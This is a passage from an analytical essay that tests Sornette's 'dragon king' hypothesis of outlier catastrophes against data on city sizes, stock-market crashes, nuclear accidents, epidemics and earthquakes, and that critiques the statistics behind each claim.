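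Wheatley and Sornette repeated the exercise for 14 countries with the sum-robust-sum statistic, varying the sample from about the top six cities to the top 35. They judged London an outlier beyond doubt. Paris had p-values of 0.1 to 0.2 as a city and, in samples of up to 25, 0.02 to 0.15 as an agglomeration. Jakarta was significant only in samples of ten or fewer, because the Indonesian curve bends and larger samples hide the gap. London's result is stable across thresholds, but it uses the same definition of a city as before and does not address London's failure to test as an outlier when measured as an agglomeration.

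City sizes also fit poorly with the assumption, shared by all these tests, that events are independent. People who move to Paris often leave other French towns, so its growth can shrink the places that the test compares it with. Historians would regard this migration as part of the explanation for Paris's size, but it makes the p-value of the DK test hard to interpret.

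## Were the great stock-market crashes dragon kings?

Market crashes were among the first events that Sornette called outliers, and markets should be one of the easier places to find a dragon king. Exchanges record every price, and price falls have thinner tails than wars or earthquakes, so an outlier doesn't have to be enormous to stand out. For falls that last minutes, α is about 4.5, and by the gap formula the largest fall has only a 4% chance of being more than twice the size of the second largest. Researchers still disagree about whether the great crashes were dragon kings, and their answers depend on how they measure a fall and which smaller falls they compare it with.

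### Why Sornette adds up the losses

Sornette plotted 28,415 daily returns (percentage changes in price from one day to the next) of the Dow Jones index from 1896 to 2000 and saw no dragon king among them. He blames the unit of measurement, writing that "by cutting the mammoth in pieces, we only observe mice". A crash can last several days, and daily returns split it into separate, smaller losses.

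He gives a simplified example. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index, falls by 10% in a day about once every four years, or on one trading day in 1,000. If daily returns were independent, three such falls in a row would have a probability of one in a billion, which is once every 4 million years at 250 trading days a year. Yet markets around the world have had many crashes of about this size in recent decades.

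Treating losses as independent is a mistake, because one loss can cause another. For example, investors who use portfolio insurance limit their risk by selling shares as prices fall, which pushes prices down further. Sornette therefore measures drawdowns. A drawdown is the total fall in price from a peak to the next low, however many days it takes.

The example is a good argument for measuring drawdowns but not for dragon kings. Even moderate dependence between days makes a run of large falls much more likely. If a 10% fall raised the chance of another the next day to one in ten, three in a row would happen about once every 400 years. If it raised the chance to one in three, they would happen every 36 years. Turbulent days also tend to cluster when there is no crash, so small drawdowns contain some of this dependence too. To show that crashes are dragon kings, an analyst needs evidence that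 the largest drawdowns exceed what one would extrapolate from the smaller ones.

### The 1% above the curve

Johansen and Sornette's *Stock market crashes are outliers* (1998) begins by calling it a "widely held misconception" that large crashes are just the largest events of a distribution. In about 20 years of Nasdaq data, a single smooth curve described roughly 99% of the drawdowns. A few larger ones lay above it, including the crashes of October 1987 and April 2000. Johansen and Sornette rejected, at the 99.9% confidence level, the hypothesis that these came from the same distribution as the rest.

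They reported similar outliers in other major stock markets, currencies, bonds and commodities. For 30 large American companies, they rescaled each company's drawdowns by their characteristic size. The curves then coincided for ordinary falls but separated for the largest.

This evidence is broad, but the fitted curve was a stretched exponential, the same thin-tailed kind that Paris had stood out above. The Nasdaq curve's tail was only slightly heavier than an exponential's. Under that curve, drawdowns beyond 20 times the characteristic size are about 100 times rarer than those beyond 10 times. Under a power law with α = 3, Sornette's figure for daily moves of the Dow, they are eight times rarer. The rejection at 99.9% therefore shows that the largest falls didn't follow this curve, but not whether they would have exceeded one with a heavier tail.

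### Janczura and Weron's reanalysis

Janczura and Weron tested the Nasdaq drawdowns from February 1971 to May 2000 by drawing a confidence band around a fitted curve. For any size $x$, the curve gives the probability $F(x)$ that a drawdown is no larger than $x$. In a sample of $n$ independent drawdowns, the observed share varies around $F(x)$ with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{F(x)\,[1-F(x)]}{n}}.$$

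Suppose the curve implies that 1% of 1,000 drawdowns should exceed some size. The expected number is 10, with a 95% band from about 4 to 16. If 25 drawdowns exceed that size, the curve describes the tail poorly.

When Janczura and Weron fitted the curve to the whole sample, most of the largest 10% of drawdowns were outliers, which agreed with Johansen and Sornette. When they fitted it only to drawdowns ranked between the top 10% and the top 1%, which they preferred, none of the largest were outliers. They found a similar difference for insured losses from catastrophes between 1990 and 2004. There were two outliers when they fitted a power law to all the claims and none when they fitted it to the 10%–1% range, even though the data included Hurricane Andrew and the attacks of 11 September 2001.

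Sornette and Ouillon replied that the result supports dragon kings. In their view, the smallest 90% of drawdowns follow one distribution and the largest 10% follow another with a heavier tail, which must come from a different mechanism. They argue that the top 10% form a homogeneous group, so a test within that group would find no outliers.

This reply is weak. Janczura and Weron left the top 1% of drawdowns out of their preferred fit, roughly the share that Johansen and Sornette had called outliers. Those drawdowns could have exceeded the curve fitted to the next 9%, but they did not. Treating the whole top 10% as dragon kings also makes the term much less useful, because a tenth of all drawdowns can hardly be exceptional. A single distribution with a heavier tail than a stretched exponential would produce the same pattern without a second mechanism.

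The stricter fit does sometimes find outliers. Janczura and Weron used it and found some in Australian electricity prices, though almost none in German ones. The Nasdaq result doesn't rule out a small second population, but someone who extrapolated from moderately large falls would not have been badly wrong about the crashes.

### Crashes that last minutes

Filimonov and Sornette looked for dragon kings within single trading days, using prices recorded every 30 seconds from 2005 to 2011 for futures on 20 share indices. (A future is a contract to buy or sell something at a later date for a price agreed now.) Each contract had between about 46,000 and 195,000 drawdowns, typically lasting one to two minutes.

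Filimonov and Sornette also changed the definition of a drawdown so that a tiny rebound no longer ends it. If a price falls by 20%, rises by 0.01% and falls by another 20%, there are two drawdowns of 20% under the simple definition, although investors have lost about 36%. They ignored rebounds smaller than the previous trading day's volatility, measured as the typical size of a 30-second price move. They then divided each drawdown by that volatility so that calm and turbulent periods could be compared.

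To test whether the order of the returns mattered, they shuffled the 30-second returns within each day, which kept every individual move but broke up any runs of losses. Large drawdowns were rarer in the shuffled data, as expected from Sornette's argument about mammoths and mice. In the original data, more than half of the drawdowns in the power-law tail contained no 30-second return from the tail of the return distribution. Runs of losses therefore explain most large drawdowns, but not all of the very largest. In four contracts, including those on the S&P 500 and the Dow, a few extreme drawdowns survived the shuffling because a single enormous return accounted for almost their entire size.

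Filimonov and Sornette's test flagged 11 drawdowns in seven of the 20 contracts as dragon kings. Wheatley and Sornette later acknowledged that the test used the wrong distribution when there were several suspected dragon kings. This error undermines the results for France, Germany and Britain, where the test flagged two or three drawdowns each, but it should not matter for the Spanish contract and the three American ones, which had only one suspect each.

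Wheatley and Sornette repeated the analysis with their inward test on 11 American and European contracts, and found outliers in eight. This proportion somewhat overstates how common outliers are, because the nine contracts they left out, from Italy, Asia, Australia and Brazil, were all ones in which the earlier test had found no dragon-king drawdowns. The number of outliers was also uncertain in some contracts. It was stable across sample sizes for France and Britain, but they admit that the choice between none and seven for the S&P 500 was subjective.

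The eight contracts are not independent pieces of evidence either. When Filimonov and Sornette pooled all 20 contracts and applied the U-test, they found 23 outlying drawdowns, 16 of which happened on 7 July 2005, 6 May 2010 or 27 December 2010. Traders buy and sell in several markets at once, so a sudden fall in one index soon spreads to the others.

### The Flash Crash and the London bombings

In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, the price of S&P 500 futures fell by 5.7% in four minutes and recovered by 4% over the next three. Using their corrected test, Wheatley and Sornette found the crash to be an outlier in all three American contracts. American regulators concluded that high-frequency traders, whose computers trade within fractions of a second, greatly amplified the fall but did not start it.

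There is also some evidence of an unusual mechanism. Filimonov and Sornette had earlier estimated the share of price movements triggered by previous movements rather than by news. Suppose that each trade triggers 0.8 further trades on average. One trade prompted by news then leads to five in total, because $1 + 0.8 + 0.8^2 + \dots = 5$. At 0.95 the total is 20, and at 1 it has no limit. Filimonov and Sornette found that the market had reached this critical level slightly before and during the Flash Crash.

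That makes the Flash Crash the best candidate for a dragon king among the market falls, since the claim about its origin doesn't depend only on its size. But the same mechanism operates in ordinary markets, where Wheatley and Sornette say that previous trades trigger up to 70–80% of trades over short periods. The Flash Crash differed in degree, as did the sandpile with a hidden surplus.

Share prices fell across Europe on 7 July 2005 after suicide bombers attacked London's public transport during the morning rush hour. Wheatley and Sornette found outliers from that day in the French, German, British, Swiss and Spanish contracts. The falls meet the statistical half of the definition, but their cause came from outside the market. A test of size can't distinguish them from falls that began inside it. In Filimonov and Sornette's analysis, the p-value was 0.03 for the Spanish contract on the day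 of the bombings and 0.02 for the S&P 500 contract in the Flash Crash.

The two events do differ once we stop dividing by the previous day's volatility. The table uses Filimonov and Sornette's figures.

| Index and event | Fall in index points | Fall as a multiple of the previous day's volatility | Largest fall in points, 2005–2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, London bombings | 206 | 148 | 580 |
| Britain, London bombings | 113.5 | 176 | 138 |
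| Germany, London bombings | 86.5 | 112 | 141 |
| S&P 500, Flash Crash | 59.5 | 133 | 59.5 |
| Dow Jones, Flash Crash | 551 | 165 | 551 |

The Flash Crash was the largest fall on either measure. In points, the falls after the bombings were not the largest in any of these three European contracts, and the Spanish one was little more than a third of the record. They became outliers because the market had been calm the day before. Points are a crude measure when an index rises and falls over seven years, but that probably can't explain a gap as large as Spain's. Dividing by recent volatility is reasonable for studying surprises, but a bank that wants to know how much it could lose also needs the raw figures.

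The answer also depends on whether drawdowns are measured by size or by speed. The Flash Crash was an outlier in size, but its speed was consistent with the power law for speeds, even though it was the fastest drawdown in all three American contracts.

### Was Black Monday an outlier?

The most famous crash is Black Monday, 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell by 22.6%. In *Identifying multiple outliers in heavy-tailed distributions with an application to market crashes* (2007), Schluter and Trede concluded that it was "not a structurally unusual event". Wheatley and Sornette reached the opposite conclusion from the same daily returns, which run from January 1977 to January 2005.

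Both pairs worked with "whitened" returns. To whiten a return, an analyst subtracts the part predictable from the previous day's return and divides the remainder by the volatility expected from recent days. The Dow fell by only 6.9% on 13 October 1989, but after whitening, that fall was similar in size to Black Monday's.

| | Schluter and Trede | Wheatley and Sornette |
|---|---|---|
| Number of returns used to fit the tail | 732 | 200 |
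| Number of suspected outliers | 2 | 6 |
| Comparison | Each suspect with the next-largest fall | The six suspects together with the whole sample |
| Result | No outliers at the 5% level | Six outliers, p = 0.04 |

Wheatley and Sornette objected to the sample of 732 because the survival curve bends below the largest 200 falls, and including the bend makes Black Monday look less surprising than it should. They also objected to comparing Black Monday with the next-largest fall, since the fall of 1989 was close enough in size to mask it. Schluter and Trede's outward test would have avoided this problem if those two falls had been much larger than the third. But Wheatley and Sornette read the graph as showing six or seven falls rising above the curve together, and the test can't avoid masking in that case.

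They supported this reading by fitting separate power laws to two parts of the tail. Among the largest 200 falls, the exponent was 1.8 for the top seven and 3.8 for the other 193. If the power law for the 193 held throughout, the probability of a difference this large would be 0.02. The DK test with six suspects also gave p-values below 0.04 for every sample they tried, from 20 falls to 200.

Their criticism of the larger sample is convincing, but their positive case is weaker. They chose the cutoff of 200 and the six suspects after looking at the graph, and didn't correct the p-values for this. When they compared the two-part model with a single power law directly, the p-value was 0.07, which passes their usual 10% standard but would fail the 5% standard that Schluter and Trede used. Testing six falls as a group also risks swamping. They call Black Monday "unambiguously" an outlier, which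 is too strong. Sornette and Wei again report outliers in financial crashes and stock returns, but the same caution applies.

### Which falls count as ordinary

The dispute is mostly about which ordinary events to include in the baseline, as it was with the German cities. Using as much data as possible is not a neutral choice, because including more small falls can push the result in either direction. For the Nasdaq, it pulled a stretched exponential towards the many small drawdowns, which made the crashes look extraordinary. For the Dow, it lowered the exponent of a power law and made Black Monday look ordinary.

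In principle, extreme value theory supports fitting the curve only to fairly large falls. Janczura and Weron did this for multi-day drawdowns and found no outliers. Wheatley and Sornette also did it and found six, but they studied whitened daily returns. Whitening removes much of the dependence between days, which Sornette's original argument treated as the essential feature of a crash, so neither side in the Black Monday dispute tested that argument.

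Evidence about what caused the crashes might help where the statistics are inconclusive. Johansen and Sornette found that two-thirds of their outlying drawdowns were crashes that followed bubbles. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of ordinary drawdowns also followed bubbles. Interpreting it also requires a way to identify a bubble before it ends, which the group's log-periodic forecasts have not clearly provided.

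The six outlying falls in the Dow have even less in common. Wheatley and Sornette link those of October 1987 and October 1997 to bursting bubbles, and the fall of 1989 to trouble in the market for junk bonds, which are loans to risky companies. Another came on 17 September 2001, when American stock markets reopened after the terrorist attacks. They have no clear explanation for the remaining two, on 15 November 1991 and on a date they give as 9 November 1986 (a Sunday, so probably a misprint). Nobody has yet identified one amplifying mechanism that would set all six days apart from the other large falls.

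## Do the worst nuclear accidents and epidemics lie beyond the tail?

Nuclear accidents are much rarer than falls in share prices, but researchers can measure their size by both cost and radiation released, and investigators usually find out how each one happened. They should therefore be a good place to look for events that are unusual in both size and origin. In *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015) concluded that the worst accidents form a "runaway disaster regime", and Wheatley and Sornette made a similar claim about epidemics. The radiation data give the nuclear claim some support, and the cost data give it less. The published test for epidemics does not match the numbers reported with it.

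### Counting the accidents

The nuclear industry estimates its risks through probabilistic safety analysis, in which engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage a reactor and give each a probability. The result depends on how complete the list is. Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of precursor accidents in nuclear power*, report that the American regulator's models missed 30% of the significant near-accidents in the United States between 2000 and 2010. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, a 2012 paper, compared such an analysis with recorded losses. The analysis predicted a thin tail, but the losses followed a power law.

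Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette therefore started from the historical record. They searched English-language papers, company filings and news reports for events that had killed at least one person or done at least $50,000 of property damage. They included events from any stage of the fuel cycle, including mines and enrichment plants. The cost of each event covers damage, emergency response, cleanup, evacuation, lost output, fines and insurance claims in 2013 dollars, plus $6 million for each death.

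The preprint lists 174 events from 1946 to 2014, only 33 of which have a radiation figure. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) expanded the list to 216 events, 104 of which cost at least $20 million. The journal version of the preprint (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) has nearly the same tail exponent, between 0.5 and 0.6.

### Fewer accidents, heavier tail

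The rate of accidents costing at least $20 million fell from the 1970s onwards and dropped again after Chernobyl in 1986. It then levelled off at two or three accidents a year per thousand reactors, which is about one a year for the 388 reactors in operation.

The costs changed after the accident at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in March 1979. The median fell from $283 million for the 44 accidents before 1980 to $77 million for the 59 later ones. If both groups had come from the same distribution, a difference this large between them would have had a probability of 0.015. But the later accidents had a much heavier tail, with α about 0.55 for any threshold between $20 million and $1 billion.

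Wheatley and colleagues suggest that the reforms after Three Mile Island may have suppressed moderate accidents but made extreme ones larger, a pattern researchers have described in other engineered systems. They also say operators probably began reporting more small accidents. Better reporting would lower the median even if the plants were no safer. It can't explain the cost of Chernobyl or Fukushima, but neither accident looks like a side effect of the reforms, since Chernobyl began in a Soviet reactor with a flawed design and Fukushima began with a tsunami.

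### The share of the largest event

In the preprint, the Fukushima accident of 2011 accounts for about 60% of the cost of all 174 events. An ordinary power law with α below 1 often produces such a share, so the share doesn't by itself show that Fukushima was a dragon king.

Suppose that the largest of $n$ events has size $M$. The others lie between the threshold $u$ and $M$, and their average size is about

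$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\,u^{\alpha}M^{1-\alpha}.$$

Multiplying by $n$ and dividing by $M$ gives the combined size of the others relative to the largest:

$$\frac{\text{all others}}{M} \approx \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\; n\left(\frac{M}{u}\right)^{-\alpha}.$$

The last part, $n(M/u)^{-\alpha}$, is the number of events that the power law predicts above $M$, and it averages one. The total is therefore on average $1 + \alpha/(1-\alpha) = 1/(1-\alpha)$ times the largest event. As a rule of thumb, the largest event's share is about $1-\alpha$, or 45% for α = 0.55. Wheatley and Sornette note that a share of 60% corresponds to α = 0.4.

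The largest event's share of the total also varies widely between samples. At α = 0.55, it is at least 60% in about 46% of large samples, so a share as large as Fukushima's is not unusual.

Fukushima's cost is no more surprising than its share. Under the fitted power law, the most expensive of 59 accidents has a 34% chance of costing at least $166 billion, as Fukushima did. With the exponent of 0.61 that Wheatley and colleagues fitted without using the sizes of the three costliest accidents, the chance is still about 25%. Fukushima cost 5.2 times as much as Chernobyl, whose cost the preprint puts at $32 billion. Under the fitted power law, the chance of a gap at least that large between the two costliest accidents is 40%.

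Wheatley and colleagues also tested the three costliest accidents since 1980 as a group. The third was the 1995 accident at Monju, a prototype reactor in Tsuruga, Japan. The dragon-king test gave p-values of about 0.09 to 0.11, on either side of their lenient 10% threshold. They wrote that the largest costs appear to continue along a straight line, as one would expect without dragon kings.

### Four large releases of radiation

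The better case uses the Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale. An accident that releases $R$ terabecquerels of radioactive material has magnitude

$$M = \log_{10}(20R),$$

so each step of one means ten times as much radiation. Magnitudes between 2 and 5 fit a power law well. Then come four accidents far above the rest: Chernobyl (8.0), Three Mile Island (7.9), Fukushima (7.5) and Kyshtym (7.3), a Soviet accident of 1957. The next largest, at the Rocky Flats plant in Colorado, had a magnitude of 5.2, which means that it released less than a hundredth as much as Kyshtym.

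How surprising this is depends on the slope of the fitted line, which 15 accidents do not determine well. The fit to the 15 accidents above magnitude 3.5, made without using the sizes of the top four, has a slope of 0.72 per step of magnitude, with a standard error of 0.3. At that slope, the power law predicts about one accident at least as large as Kyshtym and a 1.4% chance of four or more. If the slope is one standard error lower, it predicts three such accidents and a 36% chance of four or more.

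(The preprint treats this 0.72 as similar to the 0.61 for costs, but the units differ. The magnitudes use logarithms to base 10 and the cost exponent uses natural logarithms. On the scale used for α elsewhere, the radiation exponent is about 0.31.)

Wheatley and Sornette applied several tests to these data.

| Test | 15 largest releases | 20 largest releases |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture model | p = 0.01 | p = 0.06 |
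| Outward test | Four outliers | No outliers |
| DK test | p = 0.13 | p = 0.33 |
| Inward test | No outliers (p = 0.48) | No outliers (p = 0.84) |

The conclusion rests on the mixture model and the 15 largest releases, the most favourable combination in the table. There were good reasons for both choices. The inward test nearly always misses a cluster, so its failure to find anything here is weak evidence against one. Masking also weakens the DK test. The curve bends when the sample includes 20 releases, which makes the power law a poor null model.

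But the researchers chose the test after seeing the cluster. The mixture model also gives too many false alarms at this sample size, 16% instead of 10%. The preprint reports p = 0.04 for a mixture model with exactly the same fitted values. A crude correction for trying four tests multiplies the p-value by four, which raises 0.01 to 0.04 and 0.04 to 0.16.

For costs, the same authors relied on other tests because the three most expensive accidents are spread out. The DK test gave p = 0.05 in the smaller samples, while the mixture model gave 0.96 in one sample and 0.18 in another. Each choice of test is defensible on its own, but in both cases the authors knew what the outliers looked like when they decided which test to believe. The radiation data seem to offer weak evidence of a separate group of accidents, and more data could easily eliminate it.

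Wheatley and colleagues suggest a plausible mechanism, in which a cascade of failures makes an accident uncontrollable beyond some point. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant also flooded Fukushima Daini, about 10 km to the south. One external power line survived at Daini, the operators kept control, and no core melted. So a small difference in which equipment survived separated a near miss from a catastrophe. A reactor also contains a limited amount of radioactive material, so accidents that release much of it would tend to have similar magnitudes.

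Not all four accidents fit this account. Kyshtym was an explosion in a waste tank at a weapons complex and did not involve a reactor core. If it is excluded and the slope stays at 0.72, the chance of the remaining cluster rises from 1.4% to about 4%. Three Mile Island had a core meltdown, but much of what escaped was gas that dispersed without contaminating the land. Its magnitude is almost the same as Chernobyl's, although its consequences outside the plant were far smaller.

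### The price of an accident

The costs have changed so much between versions that the name of the largest accident has changed too.

| Accident | 2015 preprint | 2016 estimate | 2018 database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chernobyl | $32 billion | $259 billion | $213–356 billion |
| Fukushima | $166 billion | $166 billion | $244–415 billion |
| Three Mile Island | $2.8 billion | About $11 billion | $110–225 billion |

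The 2016 figures for Chernobyl and Fukushima come from a University of Sussex news release. *Open Comprehensive Nuclear Events Database* (Wheatley, Kröger and colleagues, 2018) is the source for the last column, which is in 2017 dollars. In the 2016 figures, Chernobyl and Fukushima together made up 84% of all costs. Chernobyl accounted for about half, so Fukushima's share was no longer the 60% reported in the preprint.

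The new estimate for Three Mile Island is $100–200 billion, most of it for safety improvements that regulators around the world required afterwards. Wheatley and colleagues say that one could arguably exclude these improvements because they were beneficial, which would reduce the cost to $10–25 billion. Whether the accident belongs with Chernobyl and Fukushima therefore depends on whether the improvements are counted.

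An accident's cost can be a poor guide to its danger. In 2007 an earthquake shut down the seven reactors at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa in Japan. The shutdown and repairs cost $12.6–16.1 billion, but the accident scored zero on the International Nuclear Event Scale, the official scale of severity from 0 to 7. In 1999, workers at a small fuel plant in Tokaimura set off a nuclear chain reaction that killed two of them. That accident scored four but cost $200–300 million.

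The 2018 database has about 900 events, more than 90% of them with official sources, and an expert in nuclear technology reviewed the entries. Its authors, including two of the original paper's three, call it "of much higher quality" than the earlier one. They also call it "improper and misleading" to count experimental reactors and weapons facilities among the core-damage accidents of commercial plants, which is a problem for any argument that relies on Kyshtym, an accident at a weapons facility.

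In the new database, the three major accidents account for about 80% of costs. At the midpoints of their ranges, Fukushima cost about $330 billion, Chernobyl $285 billion and Three Mile Island $168 billion, while the next most costly accident, a 1975 fire at Browns Ferry in Alabama, cost about $43 billion. The three weighted gaps between these costs average 1.8, almost exactly what a power law with α = 0.55 would give. The DK test would therefore not flag these accidents as unusual, although it has little power to detect outliers that cluster together.

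### Are reactors alike enough to pool?

Some nuclear experts object to projecting a rate forward from past accidents, because they do not think the rate is stable. Every reactor is different, and operators modify their plants after each serious accident, so the next one never happens at quite the same kind of plant.

Wheatley and colleagues replied in the preprint that insurers' clients also learn from accidents, yet insurers still find stable patterns in the claims. In the 2018 analysis of near-accidents, the ETH group added that most reactors belong to the same generation, come from a few suppliers and face similar hazards. Each major accident also followed a similar failure at another plant. A relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse in Ohio in 1977, two years before one did at Three Mile Island. A fuel channel failed at Leningrad in 1975, in a reactor of the same type as Chernobyl's. Flooding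 cut power at Blayais in France in 1999, as it later did at Fukushima.

Because these forerunners show that plants share weaknesses, they are a good argument for pooling some of the plants' data, but they don't show that all plants have the same accident rate. In the preprint, the rate of expensive accidents since 1980 was about three times as high in North America as in Western Europe, though part of that difference may come from more open reporting in the United States. The ETH group also estimated that the frequency of serious core damage in American reactors fell about a hundredfold after Three Mile Island.

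### The forecasts

The preprint used the rate and size distribution of accidents to forecast a 50% chance of an accident at least as expensive as Fukushima within 50 years, Chernobyl within 27 years, and Three Mile Island within 10 years. *Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* gave 60–150 years for Fukushima and 10–20 for Three Mile Island. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) put the standard error of such estimates at about 50%.

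These forecasts define accidents by cost, so "a Chernobyl event" means an accident that costs $32 billion, whatever happens to the reactor. If Chernobyl's cost is put at $259 billion instead, an accident that costly becomes rarer in the forecasts than one as costly as Fukushima.

The dragon-king assumption somewhat shortens the forecast wait for another accident as costly as Fukushima. Wheatley and colleagues represented dragon kings with a heavier tail for accidents above $1.1 billion. They estimated its exponent, α = 0.4, from five accidents, with a standard error of 0.19. The heavier tail raises the annual chance of losses at least as large as Fukushima's from 0.54–0.82% under the ordinary power law to 0.88–1.3%, depending on the accident rate. The waiting time for a 50% chance falls from 85–128 years to 53–79 years. Even without dragon kings, another accident on this scale is about as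 likely as not within a century or so, if the fleet and its safety stay as they were.

The average annual loss depends mostly on the largest accident the analyst assumes is possible. With α below 1 and no upper limit on the cost of an accident, the average is infinite. The average is $1.5 billion a year if no accident can cost more than Fukushima, and about $5.5 billion if one could cost ten times as much.

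The group later took a much more relaxed tone. The 2018 analysis of near-accidents estimated the cost of accidents at about 0.1 US cents per kilowatt-hour, similar to wind and solar power and several times lower than fossil fuels. But this equals $10 million per reactor per year, or $3.9 billion for 388 reactors, which lies between the two earlier estimates. The tone changed in large part because the earlier papers compared the annual loss with the price of a new plant, while the 2018 analysis divided it by the electricity produced.

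Sornette and Ayoub (2022), in *Comprehensive Empirical Assessment of Nuclear Power Risks*, used a larger database of near-accidents and again reported a power law with a dragon-king regime above it. They attributed 95% of the risk to external causes and calculated that designing for these causes could reduce accidents on the scale of Fukushima to about one in 300 years. This is useful to engineers, but it does not fit well with the hope that dragon kings develop inside a system and give warning there.

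### Epidemics since 1960

Wheatley and Sornette use epidemic data covering 1,368 outbreaks from 1900 to 2015. They added the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009 because their source left out pandemics or counted only one country's deaths from them.

Small outbreaks are missing from the early part of the record, so they fitted the power law only to outbreaks since 1960. The 168 with more than 300 deaths gave α = 1.05, with a standard error of 0.08. They then looked at the 14 events with more than 10,000 deaths, 13 of which they place before 1960. (This count must be wrong, since the pandemics of 1968 and 2009 were both later and both far above 10,000.)

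To make the test as hard as possible, they took the smallest of the 14, a cholera outbreak that killed 10,276 people in Egypt in 1947, and added it to the 167 modern outbreaks with between 300 and 10,000 deaths. The DK test gave p = 0.002. They concluded that the other 13 must be outliers too, since all were larger.

The p-value of 0.002 can't be right if the other figures are. With α near 1.05, the test gives a value that low only if the largest event is several hundred times the size of the second largest, but the largest event in the sample is only 34 times the size of the smallest (10,276 against 300). Under the fitted power law, about four of 168 outbreaks would also be expected to exceed the Egyptian one. The table gives the chance that the largest of 168 ordinary outbreaks would be at least as deadly as each event.

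| Event | Deaths | Chance under the post-1960 power law |
|---|---|---|
| Cholera in Egypt, 1947 | 10,276 | 98% |
| Swine flu, 2009 | 150,000 | 22% |
| Hong Kong flu, 1968 | 1 million | 3% |
| Spanish flu, 1918 | 50 million | 0.06% |

By this standard, the cholera outbreak and the swine flu are ordinary, while the Spanish flu is far beyond the curve. Wheatley and Sornette attribute this to troop movements in the First World War, which carried the virus from American camps to Europe and between armies, and to governments that censored news of the disease instead of acting against it. This is better evidence of a special origin than they offer for any of the other events.

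The comparison is questionable even for the Spanish flu. The ordinary events come from an age of antibiotics, wider vaccination and better sanitation, so they show how extreme such a pandemic would be today but are a poor guide to whether it was extreme for 1918. If the exponent had been 0.7 at that time, the chance of a pandemic that large would have been nearly 4%. Nobody can estimate the true exponent from this record because the small outbreaks are missing.

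The data also mix worldwide pandemics with outbreaks that the source mostly counted by country. Splitting a pandemic into national counts makes the ordinary tail thinner, much as splitting a market crash into single days does. AIDS is missing, although it belongs to the modern period and had killed about 36 million people by 2014. Including it would have given the modern tail an extreme event of its own.

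Researchers who study a longer history disagree about which single curve fits the death tolls of all major epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb collected data on 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19, and called their death tolls "extremely fat-tailed", meaning that the tail follows a power law. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the data and found that a power law was possible but that thinner-tailed distributions could explain them equally well. One alternative, described in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), is a lognormal distribution cut off at its lower end. *Moments of undersampled distributions* (2024) argues that such alternatives fit better, and that using a power law to calculate an average is absurd because an epidemic cannot kill more people than there are. If either curve describes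 all 72 epidemics, the deadliest pandemics do not need a separate distribution.

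## Which catastrophes have turned out to fit the ordinary tail?

A single curve may describe all the great epidemics, and researchers have reached similar conclusions about landslides, wildfires, volcanic eruptions, terrorist attacks and wars. The largest of these events fall on or below the line fitted to the smaller ones, or above it by no more than chance can explain. Earthquakes are harder to classify. Seismologists spent decades testing a theory that closely resembles the dragon-king hypothesis, and it did badly, but Sornette and his colleagues have revived part of it.

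### Characteristic earthquakes

Earthquake sizes follow the Gutenberg–Richter law. If $N(m)$ is the number of earthquakes of at least magnitude $m$ in a given region and period, then

$$N(m) = 10^{a - bm},$$

where $a$ reflects how active the region is and $b$ is usually close to 1. Earthquakes therefore become about ten times rarer with each unit of magnitude. One unit also corresponds to about 32 times as much energy, so this is a power law in energy with $\alpha = b/1.5$, or about 2/3.

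In 1984 Schwartz and Coppersmith proposed that individual faults depart from the Gutenberg–Richter law. In their characteristic-earthquake model, each segment of a fault repeatedly breaks in earthquakes of nearly the same magnitude. Many versions add that these earthquakes come at fairly regular intervals. Small earthquakes still follow the law, but the characteristic ones are more common than it predicts. Sornette pointed out in 2009 that this would make them dragon kings.

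The model also predicts that a segment is due for its characteristic earthquake if it has gone a long time without one. Seismologists call such a segment a seismic gap. In 1979, McCann and colleagues used this idea to rate the earthquake potential of the world's major plate boundaries. When Kagan and Jackson checked the ratings in 1991, they found that large earthquakes had been more frequent in the zones rated as having low potential. Nishenko refined the model and made more precise forecasts for zones around the Pacific in 1989 and 1991, but Kagan and Jackson found in 1995 that the earthquakes since 1989 did not support those either. Kagan, Jackson and Geller reported in *Characteristic earthquake model, 1884 – 2011, R.I.P.* (2012) that seismic-gap forecasts did worse than forecasts that assumed earthquakes happen at random times.

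This is better evidence than most of what exists for or against dragon kings, because Nishenko made his forecasts before the earthquakes happened. Kagan and colleagues give him "enormous credit" for this. But the evidence counts mainly against the idea that large earthquakes recur at regular intervals. A fault could still produce more large earthquakes than a power law predicts, at irregular intervals.

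The model's assumption about size failed in Japan. Hazard calculations for the Tohoku region divided the plate boundary into segments, which made a magnitude 9.0 earthquake seem essentially impossible. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake of that size ruptured at least three main segments. The 2004 Sumatra earthquake had also crossed several supposed segment boundaries. Kagan and colleagues argue that the model is also dangerous because it implies that a region is safe once its characteristic earthquake has happened. A large earthquake actually raises the probability of others.

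### The gap at Parkfield

The best-known characteristic sequence comes from Parkfield, on the San Andreas fault in California, which had six earthquakes of about magnitude 6 from the 1850s onwards. In 1985 seismologists gave a 95% probability that the next would come before 1993, but it came in September 2004. Kagan and colleagues also complain that the forecast was vague, since almost any earthquake there with a magnitude between 5.5 and 7.5 would have matched one of the published descriptions.

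Sornette and Ouillon summarize an analysis by Sachs and colleagues of all the earthquakes from 1972 to 2009 in the zone where the 2004 earthquake's aftershocks occurred. Extrapolating from the smaller earthquakes, Sachs and colleagues expected the largest to have a magnitude of about 5.65. The largest, the 2004 earthquake, had a magnitude of 5.95, and they took the difference as the sign of a dragon king.

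A difference of 0.30 in magnitude is a factor of $10^{1.5 \times 0.30}$, or about 2.8, in energy. If the fitted line gives an average of one earthquake of magnitude 5.65 or more, and $b$ is 1, it gives an average of $10^{-0.30} = 0.50$ earthquakes of magnitude 5.95 or more. The chance of at least one is $1 - e^{-0.50}$, or 39%, so the size of the 2004 earthquake doesn't require a special mechanism.

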